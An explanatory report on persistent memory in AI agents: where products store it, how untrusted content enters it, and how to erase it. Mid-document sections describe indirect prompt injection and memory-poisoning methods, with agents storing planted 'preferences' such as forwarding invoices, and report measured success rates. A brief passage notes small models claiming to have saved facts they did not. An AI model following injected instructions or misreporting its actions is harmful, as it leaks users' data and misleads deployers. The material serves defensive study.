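# Persistent memory in AI agents: where it is stored, how untrusted content enters it, and how to erase it

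## What is persistent agent memory, and why does it raise three questions?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser, a mailbox or a file system, that acts over several steps on a user's behalf. Persistent memory is anything an agent stores in one session and can load into its prompt in a later one, such as a note about a customer, a summary of last week's work or a procedure that worked. With it, a coding assistant can follow a repository's conventions for weeks without new instructions, and a support agent can continue a case across many conversations. But text that enters memory one day can also influence the agent's actions months later. The deployer, the person or organisation that sets up the agent and is responsible for its data and actions, therefore needs to know what the memory holds and how to remove it.

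Persistent memory is part of the software around the model. A language model computes its output from its context window, the text available to it at one moment (instructions, messages, tool results), and keeps nothing once the call ends. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes the interface as "stateless", meaning the application sends the full conversation again with every request. The application may include replies that the model never wrote. A trial feature, message threads, holds the conversation on Anthropic's side. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use, so anything that has to last longer must be stored elsewhere.

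Many agents keep nothing between tasks and start each one afresh. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) distinguishes these from agents whose behaviour depends on what they accumulated earlier. An assistant that someone opens once a week belongs to the second group if it carries notes from one week to the next, even though it doesn't run continuously. A long context window doesn't count as persistent memory, because it empties at the end of the call. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a document collection and pastes passages into the prompt, usually doesn't count either, because people curate the collection and the agent only reads it. An agent with persistent memory fills its own store from whatever it encounters in its work, including text written by strangers.

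### The store, the write and the retrieval

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe an agent's memory as a triple (S, W, R). S is the persistent store. W is a write function, which turns the current context into an update of the store, and R is a retrieval function, which takes a query and returns some of the stored entries. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, add time to the picture:

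M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)  and  c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

Here M_t is the memory after session t, and τ_t is the full record of that session: the user's request, the agent's actions, every tool result and the final response. The update U produces the new memory from the old memory and this record. At the start of a session, the retrieval ρ uses the user's request x_t to select stored material c_t, and the software puts both in the prompt.

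Tool results form part of τ_t, so anything the agent read while working may be stored. U can also change existing entries. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that almost all modern systems implement three operations, which academic surveys call formation, management and retrieval, and that management can merge or rewrite existing entries. Neither equation includes a term for who wrote a piece of text. A system can record authorship separately, but Dash and colleagues find that current systems have no robust way to track it.

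In the sample code in Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a user asks the model to remember that the customer Acme Corp prefers email follow-ups. The model cannot save anything by itself, so it outputs a request to create a file in a memory directory. The deployer's application carries out the request on storage that the deployer controls, such as a folder on disk or a database. When the session ends, the context window empties, but the sentence about Acme stays in the file.

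Suppose a colleague asks a week later for help with a support ticket from Acme. Anthropic's interface adds a standing instruction to the prompt that tells the model to view its memory directory before doing anything else. The model requests a list of files and then the contents of the relevant one, and the application returns them. The saved sentence is now in the context window with the ticket, so the agent drafts an email instead of proposing a call. In this design, the model requests memories as it works; in others, the surrounding software selects them before the model starts.

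An agent can look through a handful of files, but a store with thousands of entries needs a search, which often relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity between a query q and an entry e is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between their lists, q·e / (‖q‖‖e‖). A vector index is a data structure that stores embeddings and quickly finds the ones closest to the query, and the system then loads the best few entries. A question about how to reach Acme can thus find the note on email follow-ups even though the two share few words. The similarity score doesn't depend on whether an entry is true or who wrote it, so a false statement about Acme can score as high as a correct one.

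Compaction deals with a different limit, the size of the context window, by replacing a long history with a summary that the agent then works from. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains that this lets a long task fit inside the window and counters the drop in response quality as a conversation grows. Because a summary leaves things out, Anthropic suggests pairing compaction with memory files for information that must survive. OpenAI's compaction returns an encrypted item that carries the earlier state forward and that people are not meant to read. Compaction within one session creates persistent memory only if the agent saves the summary, as some do.

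### Facts, experiences and procedures

Dash and colleagues divide long-term memory into three types. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the environment, such as Acme's preference for email. Experience memory records what the agent did and how it turned out, such as a refund request that failed until the agent attached the original invoice. Procedural memory holds reusable instructions, such as the steps for issuing a refund. The agent loads and follows these instructions when a matching task comes up.

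Other authors classify memory differently, though the labels matter less to a deployer than the effects an entry can have. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) puts procedures under experiential memory and adds working memory, the scratchpad for the current task. CoALA, a widely used framework that borrows its terms from cognitive psychology, has working memory, episodic memory for past events, semantic memory for facts and procedural memory for skills.

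By that measure procedural memory ranks first, because it "directly governs execution" (Dash and colleagues). When the model plans its next step, other evidence in the prompt can outweigh a stored fact, whereas a stored procedure is itself the plan. Ding and colleagues rate a poisoned skill as far more dangerous than a poisoned fact, because invoking the skill runs tools. They also find that current systems rarely distinguish the two, so an advisory note is handled the same way, and trusted as much, as a procedure with real side effects. Stored facts can still do harm. A stored preference can silently set a default in a tool call, such as the address a document is sent to, and then it works much like an order.

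### Why a model can mistake data for an instruction

Indirect prompt injection occurs when a model treats text in a page, email, file or tool result as an instruction, although no authorised person gave it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate with no access to the system hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model follows it as an instruction.

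The title refers to an older flaw, in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix in advance what is command and what is data, so that the database engine can never execute the data. A language model has no equivalent, because it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens so far, and both instructions and data are tokens. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated as the database flaw can be.

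Chat software labels each message with a role, such as system, user or tool, and companies train models to put the user's instructions above anything in a tool result. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes labels, delimiters and written warnings as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. Experiments in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) help explain why. The researchers trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations to detect which role a model assigned to each piece of text. Text that sounded like a user registered as the user's even when its label marked it as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this role confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest.

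The correct rule is to look back to the last genuine role label, which even a very small network could do, as Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*. Ordinary training does not force a model to learn this rule, because the style of a message matches its label in ordinary conversations. A model can rely on style instead and make almost no mistakes until an attacker writes text whose style does not match its label.

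Measured success rates for prompt injection vary widely between tests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. All 13 were vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Later models do better on tests of this kind. The Decoder reports a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, and no successes in 129 browser scenarios.

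Edelman and colleagues also tested Opus 5 and got a very different result. The model carried out 29.7% of malicious tasks when a tool result imitated the user, and 28.6% when the user really asked. Their set-up favoured the attacker because it let through text that a careful tool would filter or alter. Even so, the contrast suggests that models have become better at recognising familiar attacks than at keeping track of who is speaking. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

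### What changes when the agent remembers

In an agent that resets between sessions, an injected instruction works only while it is in the context window, so an attacker must inject it again to affect a later session. Memory poisoning instead means getting false or hostile content stored in an agent's memory so that it affects later sessions. Dash and colleagues stress that a single successful write is enough to do this.

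Yang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an email containing instructions, disguised as a user preference, to forward outgoing invoices to a certain address. An agent without memory that follows them may leak one invoice. An agent with memory may store the supposed preference and apply it to all future invoices, long after the email has left the context window.

In the notation above, the email is a tool result in some session t₀, so the record of that session contains the attacker's text, and the update U may write it into the store. If it does, the attacker needs to do nothing further. When the user asks the agent to send an invoice in a later session, the retrieval ρ returns the entry because it concerns invoices. The entry then appears in the prompt as something the agent already knows about its user. By then, there is often no sign that the "preference" came from a stranger's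 email, which would have been the most useful warning, and deleting the email does not remove the entry from the store.

Injected content can affect a later session only if the agent writes it to memory, a later request retrieves it, and the model acts on it. Each step can fail. A poisoned entry about invoices may do nothing for months in an agent that only books travel. Still, low injection rates are less reassuring here than in a single session, because a stored injection can act again in every session that retrieves it. Repeated attempts also make a success more likely. If one attempt in 200 succeeds, roughly the best result in the public competition, and attempts are independent, then 200 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. The competition did not measure memory writes, so this figure only illustrates how small chances add up.

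Better resistance to injected instructions would also solve only part of the problem. A false statement that reads like ordinary company policy contains no instruction, and an agent may save it because it looks useful. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the persuasion that fraudsters use on people, more than crude attempts to override a prompt.

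### The three questions

A deployer who discovers that an agent is copying invoices to a stranger has to answer three questions that can't be settled separately: where the agent stores its memory, how the email's content got into that memory and back into a prompt, and how to erase it reliably.

Erasing a memory requires knowing where it is stored, because purging an item means removing it, and anything the agent made from it, from every place where they can be read or loaded. Deleting a stored preference may leave the same content in a saved summary or an embedding, and a deployer cannot purge a copy without knowing that it exists. Finding the copies requires knowing how they arose. Dash and colleagues identify four routes by which content becomes a stored memory: an explicit instruction to save, a standing policy about what to keep, compaction, and the conversion of a finished task into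 a procedure. Content saved by different routes may end up in different places.

A purge that reaches every copy can still fail if the content returns. The original email may remain in the mailbox, where the agent can read it and store the preference again. Later sessions can also write the poison into new entries, which Yang and colleagues call propagation. For example, the agent forwards an invoice, and the memory system records this in a new entry that repeats the instruction. Closing the route by which the email entered stops new writes but leaves the existing entry active.

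How much a deployer can safely let an agent store depends on how well the deployer can undo a bad write. Undoing writes is also the least studied part of agent memory. In the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded for their survey, most of the effort goes into accumulating and retrieving state, and only 27 works provide a way to roll it back.

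## Where is an agent's memory stored?

An agent usually keeps its memory in several places. A coding assistant on a laptop may store its notes in text files, its past conversations in a database and its embeddings in an index, with a copy of the notes in a repository on another company's servers. The deployer may control only some of these. Finding a poisoned or unwanted entry therefore starts with listing the stores and the people and programs that can access each one.

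### Text files

Text files are the easiest form of memory to inspect, because any editor can open them. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, writes its memory as Markdown (plain text with light formatting marks) in a folder called the workspace on the user's machine. Each agent normally has its own workspace. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes four kinds of file: a user profile called USER.md, a file of lasting facts and decisions called MEMORY.md, a note for each day, and a diary of "dreaming", the background process that adds material from the daily notes to MEMORY.md. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, by default only the owner's account on the machine can read the memory files the software generates, though a setting can let other local users read some of them.

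OpenClaw's developers write that "there is no hidden state", meaning that the model remembers only what the software saves to disk. Some of that data is stored outside the workspace, in a single-file SQLite database that holds the conversation transcripts, the search index over the notes, and any standing intents, which are instructions to act when a certain event happens.

Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, has a much smaller main memory. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* describes one file of at most 2,200 characters for the agent's notes and another of at most 1,375 for facts about the user. Each profile, a separate set-up of the agent, has its own pair of files. The agent writes to them without asking unless the user switches approval on. Nous Research warns against pointing two running agents at the same folder, because each builds on the other's entries and they end up with a memory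 that nobody wrote. Opening the files is a more reliable way to check what Hermes has stored than asking it, because small models, roughly those under 30 billion parameters, often reply that they have saved a fact when they have not.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps what people write separate from what the model writes. People write their instructions in files called CLAUDE.md, and Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* lists four scopes for them. Administrators can install a file for everyone in an organisation, and users can't exclude it. A user can keep one file for all their projects and another for private notes on a single project. The project's own CLAUDE.md is stored in the repository with the code, so anyone whose changes the team accepts can alter what every colleague's agent loads.

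In Claude Code, the model's own notes, which Anthropic calls auto memory, stay on one machine, in a folder that all working copies of a repository share. Auto memory is on by default. Claude Code deletes old transcripts after a set period but keeps these notes until the user or the model removes them. A note can therefore outlast the transcript that would show where it came from.

Anthropic's memory tool lets the deployer choose where memory is stored. The application maps the model's files onto that storage, so customers all share one memory if the application points them at the same folder. The deployer is also responsible for capping file sizes, deleting files that nobody has used for a long time and rejecting requests for paths outside the memory directory.

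Text files are also easy to copy. OpenClaw can import notes from Claude Code, Hermes and OpenAI's Codex, and it leaves the originals in place. If the version-control program git is installed, OpenClaw sets it up in every new workspace. The developers recommend pushing the workspace to a private online repository as a backup. The repository's history keeps earlier versions of each note.

### Databases, vector indexes and knowledge graphs

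A relational database stores entries as rows in tables, which a person can read with a database tool or through the product's own search. Hermes stores every past session in SQLite, with no size limit. Docker's agent also keeps facts and preferences in a SQLite file, and Docker's *Memory Tool* says the file's default location is based on the name of the agent's configuration. OpenClaw can use a PostgreSQL server instead of SQLite, which extends access beyond the owner of one laptop to whoever administers the server.

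LangGraph, an open-source framework for building agents, divides its storage into checkpoints and stores, according to *Agent memory* by the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body. Checkpoints save the state of one conversation thread so that the agent can recover from a crash or wait for a person's approval. Stores hold facts and preferences that any thread can use. A preference that a user states in one thread can end up in both. The two need different retention rules because a checkpoint matters only while its task is unfinished.

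A vector index is the hardest of these for a person to read, but software can recover much of the original text from the embeddings it stores (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026, *Forget the Lineage*). Computing embeddings can also send the text to an outside service. OpenClaw uses OpenAI's embedding service by default, so the notes it indexes go to OpenAI unless the user chooses another provider or a local model.

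Mem0, an open-source memory layer that developers add to their agents, extracts facts from conversations and stores them with their embeddings in a vector store. It keeps separate memories for conversations, sessions, users and organisations, and several agents or teams can use the organisational memory. Ameur and colleagues read the code of version 2.2.1 and found that Mem0 also keeps raw messages and the history of each memory in a second database, an unencrypted SQLite file that a deployer would miss by inspecting only the vector store.

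Many such layers are also available as cloud services. *Hermes Agent Memory System* compares eight layers that plug into Hermes. Three run only in the cloud (including Mem0), two run only on the user's own hardware, and three offer both options. Hermes keeps using its own two files alongside any of them. Letta, formerly MemGPT, by contrast requires the agent to run inside its own software. It provides a small core memory that is always in the context window, a searchable record of conversations, and an archive for long-term storage.

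A knowledge graph stores people, projects and other entities as nodes and the relationships between them as links. Graphiti, an open-source example, attaches dates and sources to the links. If a team changes managers, the graph can hold both relationships and show which one is current. However, AAIF cites a user's report from January 2026 that Graphiti can overwrite a node's attributes, losing some history. A person can inspect a graph more easily than an index, but the old manager's name stays in the graph after the agent has stopped using it.

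### Accounts at model providers

When memory belongs to an account, the provider runs the storage and the user sees only what the settings page shows. *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes Anthropic's version as a list of short files, one for each topic, that the user can read, edit or delete. Claude's chat app and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, share this memory, so something a user mentions in conversation can shape a document that Cowork writes later. Memory is on by default for individual plans. On Team and Enterprise plans, administrators decide whether it is available, and each user then has to turn it on.

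ChatGPT has two kinds of memory. Saved memories are details that the user asked it to keep or that it chose to keep. The second kind is information from past chats, which OpenAI's *Memory FAQ* says changes as ChatGPT updates what is most useful to remember. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* says this information comes from a background process called dreaming, introduced in April 2025.

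Users can inspect ChatGPT's saved memories more easily than the rest of what it remembers. The settings have a page for managing saved memories, but the rest is shown as a summary. One user warned that this summary may leave things out, in reply to chiemi_baba's question *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?* on OpenAI's forum. The chats themselves hold another copy. In *How does Reference saved memories work?*, OpenAI tells users who want to remove something fully to delete both the saved memory and the chat in which they first shared it.

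Some hosted memories are shared by a group. Anthropic also offers a version of Claude that works in a team's chat channels, and whatever it remembers from public channels becomes available throughout the workspace. For example, it can use a decision recorded in the data engineers' channel to answer a question in the analysts' channel. This is convenient, but it also lets many people influence answers in conversations they took no part in.

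### Managed cloud services and compaction summaries

A deployer can also rent memory as a service. In Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, short-term memory holds raw events, such as messages and tool calls, and long-term memory holds what the service extracts from them, such as preferences and summaries. AWS's *Memory* explains that events carry an actor identifier and a session identifier. AWS's *How it works* adds that the actor can be a person, another agent or a piece of software. Deployers can also sort extracted memories into namespaces to keep them apart, according to AWS's *Memory organization in AgentCore Memory*. This separation depends on correct labels, so an application that gave two customers the same actor identifier would mix their memories.

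The deployer sets how long AgentCore keeps raw events, up to 365 days. HKU SPACE's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory*, a repost of an AWS article, describes this limit as applying to raw conversation data in short-term memory, so extracted memories may not expire at the same time. AWS encrypts everything with keys it manages unless the deployer supplies its own.

Compaction summaries have no fixed storage location, but a summary is normally kept with the conversation it replaces, so anyone who can open the session can open the summary. OpenAI's encrypted version is an exception because the deployer can store it but can't check what information it carries forward. AAIF points out that even a readable summary can preserve a mistaken conclusion after the evidence has left the context window.

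Compaction can also cause an agent to write outside the session. Before OpenClaw compacts a conversation, it runs a turn, hidden from the user, that reminds the agent to save anything important to the daily note. A long conversation can therefore leave traces in both the session and the workspace.

The table compares the documented arrangements as of 5 December 2026. Defaults change often, so deployers should check them for the version they use. The last four rows are based on descriptions from AAIF, Ameur and colleagues, and *Hermes Agent Memory System*. The other rows are based on the vendors' documentation.

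| System | Location | Who can read and change it | What a person can inspect | What shares it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Markdown files and a SQLite database on the user's machine | The machine's owner and the agent | All the files; the database with suitable tools | Sessions of one agent; MEMORY.md only in its main private session |
| Hermes | Two Markdown files per profile; SQLite for past sessions | The machine's owner and the agent, which needs no approval by default | Both files and all past sessions | All sessions in one profile |
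| Claude Code, CLAUDE.md | Files in the repository, the user's home folder or a system folder | The user, the team or an administrator, depending on scope | Everything | One user, a project team or an organisation |
| Claude Code, auto memory (on by default) | One local folder per repository | The user and the model | Everything | All working copies of the repository on one machine |
| Anthropic's memory tool | Storage that the deployer chooses | The deployer, and the model through the deployer's application | Everything, for the deployer | Whatever the application maps to the same store |
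| Claude account memory (on by default for individuals) | Anthropic's service | The user and the model; administrators control availability on business plans | A file for each topic | One user's chats and Cowork tasks |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI's service | The user and ChatGPT | Saved memories, and a summary that may omit details | One user's chats |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | AWS | The deployer and its agents | Events and extracted memories, for the deployer | Sessions under one actor or namespace |
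| Mem0 | The deployer's own databases, or Mem0's cloud | Whoever runs the software, and the agent | Stored text, including a separate message history | A session, a user or an organisation |
| Letta | Inside Letta's software | Whoever runs the software, and the agent | Depends on the access that the operator gives | Depends on the set-up |
| Graphiti | A graph database | The deployer and its agents | Entities, and relationships with dates | Every agent connected to the graph |
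| LangGraph | Checkpoints and stores that the deployer sets up | The deployer and its agents | Both, for the deployer | One thread for checkpoints, many threads for stores |

### State outside the memory store

Ding and colleagues argue that listing an agent's memories is not enough, because other records also determine what the agent does next. They sort an agent's lasting state into three layers. The innermost layer is the facts, skills, open tasks, shared notes and triggers that the agent carries forward. The second is a "governance envelope" around each of these items, made up of the permissions, credentials and records of origin that determine whether the agent may act on it. The outermost layer is the effects that the agent has already had on the world, such as a payment or an email.

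A task list can mislead an agent even if it contains no false facts. If the user cancels a purchase and the list still shows it as half finished, the agent may resume it. A trigger, a stored condition for acting without a prompt, can fire a week after the permission for it has expired. A credential can remain valid long after the user meant to end access. Of the 435 works in the survey, only 72 deal with authority, or what entitles a stored item to influence an action.

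Saved skills are often stored separately from other memories. OpenClaw reads them from a folder in the workspace, and a skill there overrides any skill of the same name stored elsewhere. Hermes archives a skill when the user deletes it, so the user can restore it. Credentials are also stored separately. OpenClaw keeps them outside the workspace and tells users not to put them in the workspace's repository, so a backup or search of the workspace will miss them.

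Operational copies are the easiest to overlook, because people rarely think of them as memory. In ZeroClaw Labs' published map of the folders its agent creates, the shared memory folder contains the main database, an audit database, a response cache, a Markdown snapshot of memory and an archive. Session databases and an activity trace are in other folders. Any of these other files could still contain a sentence that the user has deleted from the main database.

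Connected services hold copies that the agent doesn't own. If the agent puts a stored fact into a calendar entry or a support ticket, the copy follows that service's rules, and some effects can't be undone. Ding and colleagues therefore want each external effect to stay linked to the stored records that led to it, so that a deployer who finds a bad record can at least list what the agent did because of it.

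### A door code, from message to backup

Ameur and colleagues illustrate how a single fact spreads with the example of a user, Alice, who tells her agent that her new door code is 74200. The message goes into the log. That evening the agent writes a summary of the day and extracts a separate fact, "Alice's door code is 74200". A week later it uses the summary to write an entry in Alice's profile.

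The researchers describe these steps as a graph in which every item points back to its parents, the items that were in the model's context when it wrote the new one. The sources, such as messages and tool results, have no parents. For a source s, the closure Cl({s}) contains s and everything that descends from it:

Cl({s}) = {s, r, f, w}

Here s is Alice's message, r is the daily summary, f is the extracted fact and w is the profile entry. The summary and the fact are children of the message. The profile entry is a grandchild of the message, because the agent wrote it from the summary and may never have looked at the message again. A search limited to memories made directly from the message would miss the profile entry.

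If the system then computes embeddings (lists of numbers) for the summary, the fact and the profile entry, the code is stored in seven places, as four texts and three embeddings. A full backup taken at that point raises the count to fourteen. If Alice mentions the code again in another message, tracing the copies derived from the first message will not find the second message or the copies derived from it.

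Not every detail spreads so far. The researchers planted 35 secrets in conversations and had a model with 1.5 billion parameters, small by current standards, write the memory. The model copied 14 of the secrets exactly into at least one derived memory, and the topics of 22. The same run turned 2,795 conversational turns into 967 derived memories, far too many for a person to read after each request. Without a record of what each memory was derived from, a deployer can't assume that a secret has or hasn't spread.

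On a machine that runs OpenClaw, Alice's message would be in the transcript inside the SQLite database, the summary in the daily note, the fact in MEMORY.md and the profile entry in USER.md. The index would hold the embeddings, and with the default settings OpenAI would have received the indexed text to compute them. If Alice had followed the advice on backups, the notes would also be in an online repository. OpenClaw's developers suggest keeping some files out of that repository, such as key files and files whose names begin with "secrets", but their list would not exclude a door code stored in MEMORY.md.

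### What an inventory has to record

Published guidance covers individual memories in more detail than the places that hold them. For memory shared by several users or agents, AAIF wants deployers to know who owns each item, who may read or change it, and which user, agent, source or tool produced it. It also wants them to have rules for replacing outdated memories, resolving conflicts between writers and limiting where an update may spread. Finally, deployers need to establish what deleting an item means when other memories derive from it, and whether an operator can reconstruct how the item was written, changed or retrieved.

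Ding and colleagues propose six properties for every stored item, and unlike AAIF's list theirs covers credentials and task lists too:

- **Authority:** what permits the item to influence an action.
- **Scope:** which user, task, tool, group or period it applies to.
- **Mutability:** whether anyone can revise it, replace it or lock it.
- **Provenance:** its source, its date and the changes it has gone through.
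- **Recoverability:** whether the deployer can reverse its effects, including decisions based on it.
- **Actionability:** whether it is evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act.

Products supply only some of this information. Claude Code labels the notes it writes by type and records when it last changed them. OpenClaw can report which session last wrote to a memory file that it has excluded as untrusted. But it records only the latest write, so that session may have come after the one that caused the problem.

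Neither list has a field for physical location, which the door code example shows is essential. For Alice's profile entry, a deployer would also have to record the file that contains it, the summary it came from, the index with its embedding, the backups that include it, and the person or company that controls each of these. A system with fewer stores has fewer locations to record. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* lists disabling memory as an option, along with encrypting it and purging what is no longer needed.

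## How does untrusted content get written into memory?

To gain lasting influence over an agent, an attacker usually only has to put text where the agent will read it and hope the agent saves it. The attacker rarely needs to break into the agent's files or databases. How likely the agent is to save the text depends on what triggers a write to memory and who decides what the new entry says.

### Four write channels

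Dash and colleagues use these two points to distinguish the four routes into memory, which they call write channels.

An explicit instruction triggers the write and supplies its content. When a user asks the agent to remember that Acme prefers email, the agent stores exactly that, without further reasoning. Strangers can also write to memory this way, because a model can mistake a sentence in a supplier's PDF for a request from its user.

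An agent with a standing policy on what to remember can write to memory without being asked. Many system prompts, the fixed instructions that a model receives before the user's messages, tell the agent to save whatever seems relevant or important. Anything that arrives during a task can then lead to a write if the model judges that it fits the policy. For example, the agent may save a false statement about Acme's payment terms simply because payment terms are worth knowing.

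Compaction starts when the software reaches a threshold, such as a full context window or the end of a session. The compaction prompt and the model's summarising then determine what is stored. Text can be stored without anyone asking the agent to save it, and the summary can mix the user's statements with a third party's.

The agent can also turn a finished task into a reusable skill. It does this when it notices a new workflow, a recovery from an error, a correction from the user or a successful task. The agent alone decides that the steps are worth keeping. If one of those steps came from a hostile file, it becomes part of the skill. Hermes creates skills this way, but the version of OpenClaw in the study did not.

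The type of input doesn't determine the channel. A user who asks for a skill based on the last task is giving an explicit instruction, even though the result is a skill. A single email can enter memory as an apparent instruction, as a fact that fits the policy, or as part of a summary. Stopping the agent from obeying "remember this" requests in emails therefore closes only one of these three channels.

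### Nine weaknesses, and three that a deployer can address

Dash and colleagues say nine weaknesses leave these channels exposed: two in the model, two in the prompt and five in the system around them.

| Level | Weakness | Channels it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Cannot reliably separate instructions from data | Explicit instruction |
| Model | Cannot reliably tell which source a statement came from | Standing policy, compaction |
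| Prompt | Vague rules on what to save | Standing policy |
| Prompt | Summaries that ignore sources | Compaction |
| System | No check between the decision to write and storage | Explicit instruction, standing policy, compaction |
| System | One context window for all sources | Explicit instruction, standing policy, compaction |
| System | Outside text can bring on compaction | Compaction |
| System | No check on new skills | Skill creation |
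| System | Automatic refinement builds on poisoned skills | Skill creation |

A deployer can do little about the model's weaknesses except choose another model. The prompt and the software are easier to change, and three of their weaknesses matter most.

When the rules on what to save are vague, the model has to interpret them. OpenClaw's prompt had vague rules like these in the version that Dash and colleagues examined. An attacker doesn't need to know the exact wording of such a rule, because almost any plausible statement about a user's work will satisfy it. A narrower rule, such as saving only preferences that the user has stated, gives the model a reason to leave other things out. But the model still has to identify who made the statement, which models do badly.

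Compaction prompts usually don't ask the model to distinguish trusted sources from untrusted ones. The model keeps what seems important, and repeating a claim makes it seem more important. Outside text also takes up room in the context window, so whoever wrote it has some influence over when compaction happens and what is in the window then.

The third weakness is that the software normally stores whatever the model decides to write, including skills, without checking it first. A check at this point could catch bad entries from every channel, including those that a vague rule or careless summary let through. Hermes also revises its skills as it uses them. It treats every step that ran without an error as sound and builds later versions around it, so a harmful step that causes no errors becomes harder to remove with each revision.

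### What MPBench measured

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 test cases in six attack classes, to measure how often such writes succeed. In two classes, the hostile text commands the agent to save something. One gives the command directly, and in the other the command takes effect only after the user gives an ordinary reply, such as agreeing. A third class repeats a claim so that compaction preserves it. The other three contain no command to save. One uses a false statement that reads like normal policy or background, another uses an invented record of a past success, and the last uses a task with a harmful step that the agent then turns into a skill.

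In each case, a user gives the agent a task involving material such as files, email, a calendar or a web page, and the hostile text is somewhere in that material. When the session ends, a second language model compares the agent's memory with the entry the attacker wanted and counts the write as a success if the meaning matches. For each successful write, the researchers open a new session, ask a related question and check whether the agent's response reflects the false entry. They call the share of these responses that do so the retrieval success rate, although it measures the agent's behaviour rather than retrieval.

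The researchers ran OpenClaw and Hermes with their default prompts and memory settings. Both used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

| Attack class | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: later influence | Hermes: written | Hermes: later influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Conditional command | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Repetition before compaction | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
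| Plausible false fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| Invented past success | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Harmful step in a skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

About 5% of all attempts on OpenClaw and about 43% on Hermes affected a later session. These figures come from multiplying the two rates for each class and averaging the results.

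Because both agents ran on the same model, the gap must come from their prompts and software. The features that help Hermes learn from its work also make it easier to poison. Dash and colleagues point out that Hermes has a more permissive saving policy than OpenClaw and consolidates its notes at only 2,200 characters, a limit that hostile text reaches easily. Hermes also loads its memory into every new session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent calls a search tool.

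The gap is widest for plausible false facts, which entered OpenClaw's memory in 8.33% of cases and Hermes's in 64.50%. On Hermes, false facts got in more often than explicit commands, so screening its input only for suspicious commands would miss the type of attack that gets in more often. The detectors that Dash and colleagues tried also found commands more easily than false facts. Once stored, however, commands had more effect on later behaviour. On Hermes, explicit commands both entered memory and affected later behaviour in about 37% of attempts, compared with 27% for false facts. On OpenClaw the figures were 8% and 0.5%.

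These numbers come from a simplified test of only one model, and another might behave differently. A language model wrote the test cases from templates. For email, Slack and web browsing, the researchers put the hostile text in a labelled block next to the user's request instead of having the agent fetch it with a tool, and they told the agent to treat the block as untrusted. Real agents often get no such warning, so the true rates could be higher. But they could be lower because a real attacker can't guarantee that the agent sees the hostile text, as the test does. The averages also give each attack class equal weight, regardless of which ones attackers prefer. The comparison between the two agents is therefore more informative than either average.

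### Sleeper memory poisoning

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested six more capable models against what they call sleeper memory poisoning, in which a document causes an assistant to store a false memory about its user. The memory has no effect until a later conversation makes it relevant. The attacker controls only the document and can't see the user's memory or take part in either conversation.

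The researchers paired 700 documents, including news articles, court decisions, patents and source code, with 700 false memories. Of the memories, 500 concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personal circumstances, such as a supposed loyalty to a brand. The other 200 concerned actions by an agent, such as sending copies of files to an outside address. The researchers inserted the same attack text into every document, changing only the false memory. The user then asked an ordinary question about the document.

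In one of the two memory designs tested, the model saves memories itself with a tool. In the other, as in Mem0, a separate model called a memory manager reads the conversation afterwards and decides what to keep. The manager in this test saw only the user's question and the assistant's reply, so the false memory had to appear in the reply before the manager could store it.

A write counted as successful only if the stored memory had the meaning the attacker intended. The table gives the write rates with no defences switched on.

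| Model | Preferences, model saves | Preferences, manager saves | Actions, model saves | Actions, manager saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |

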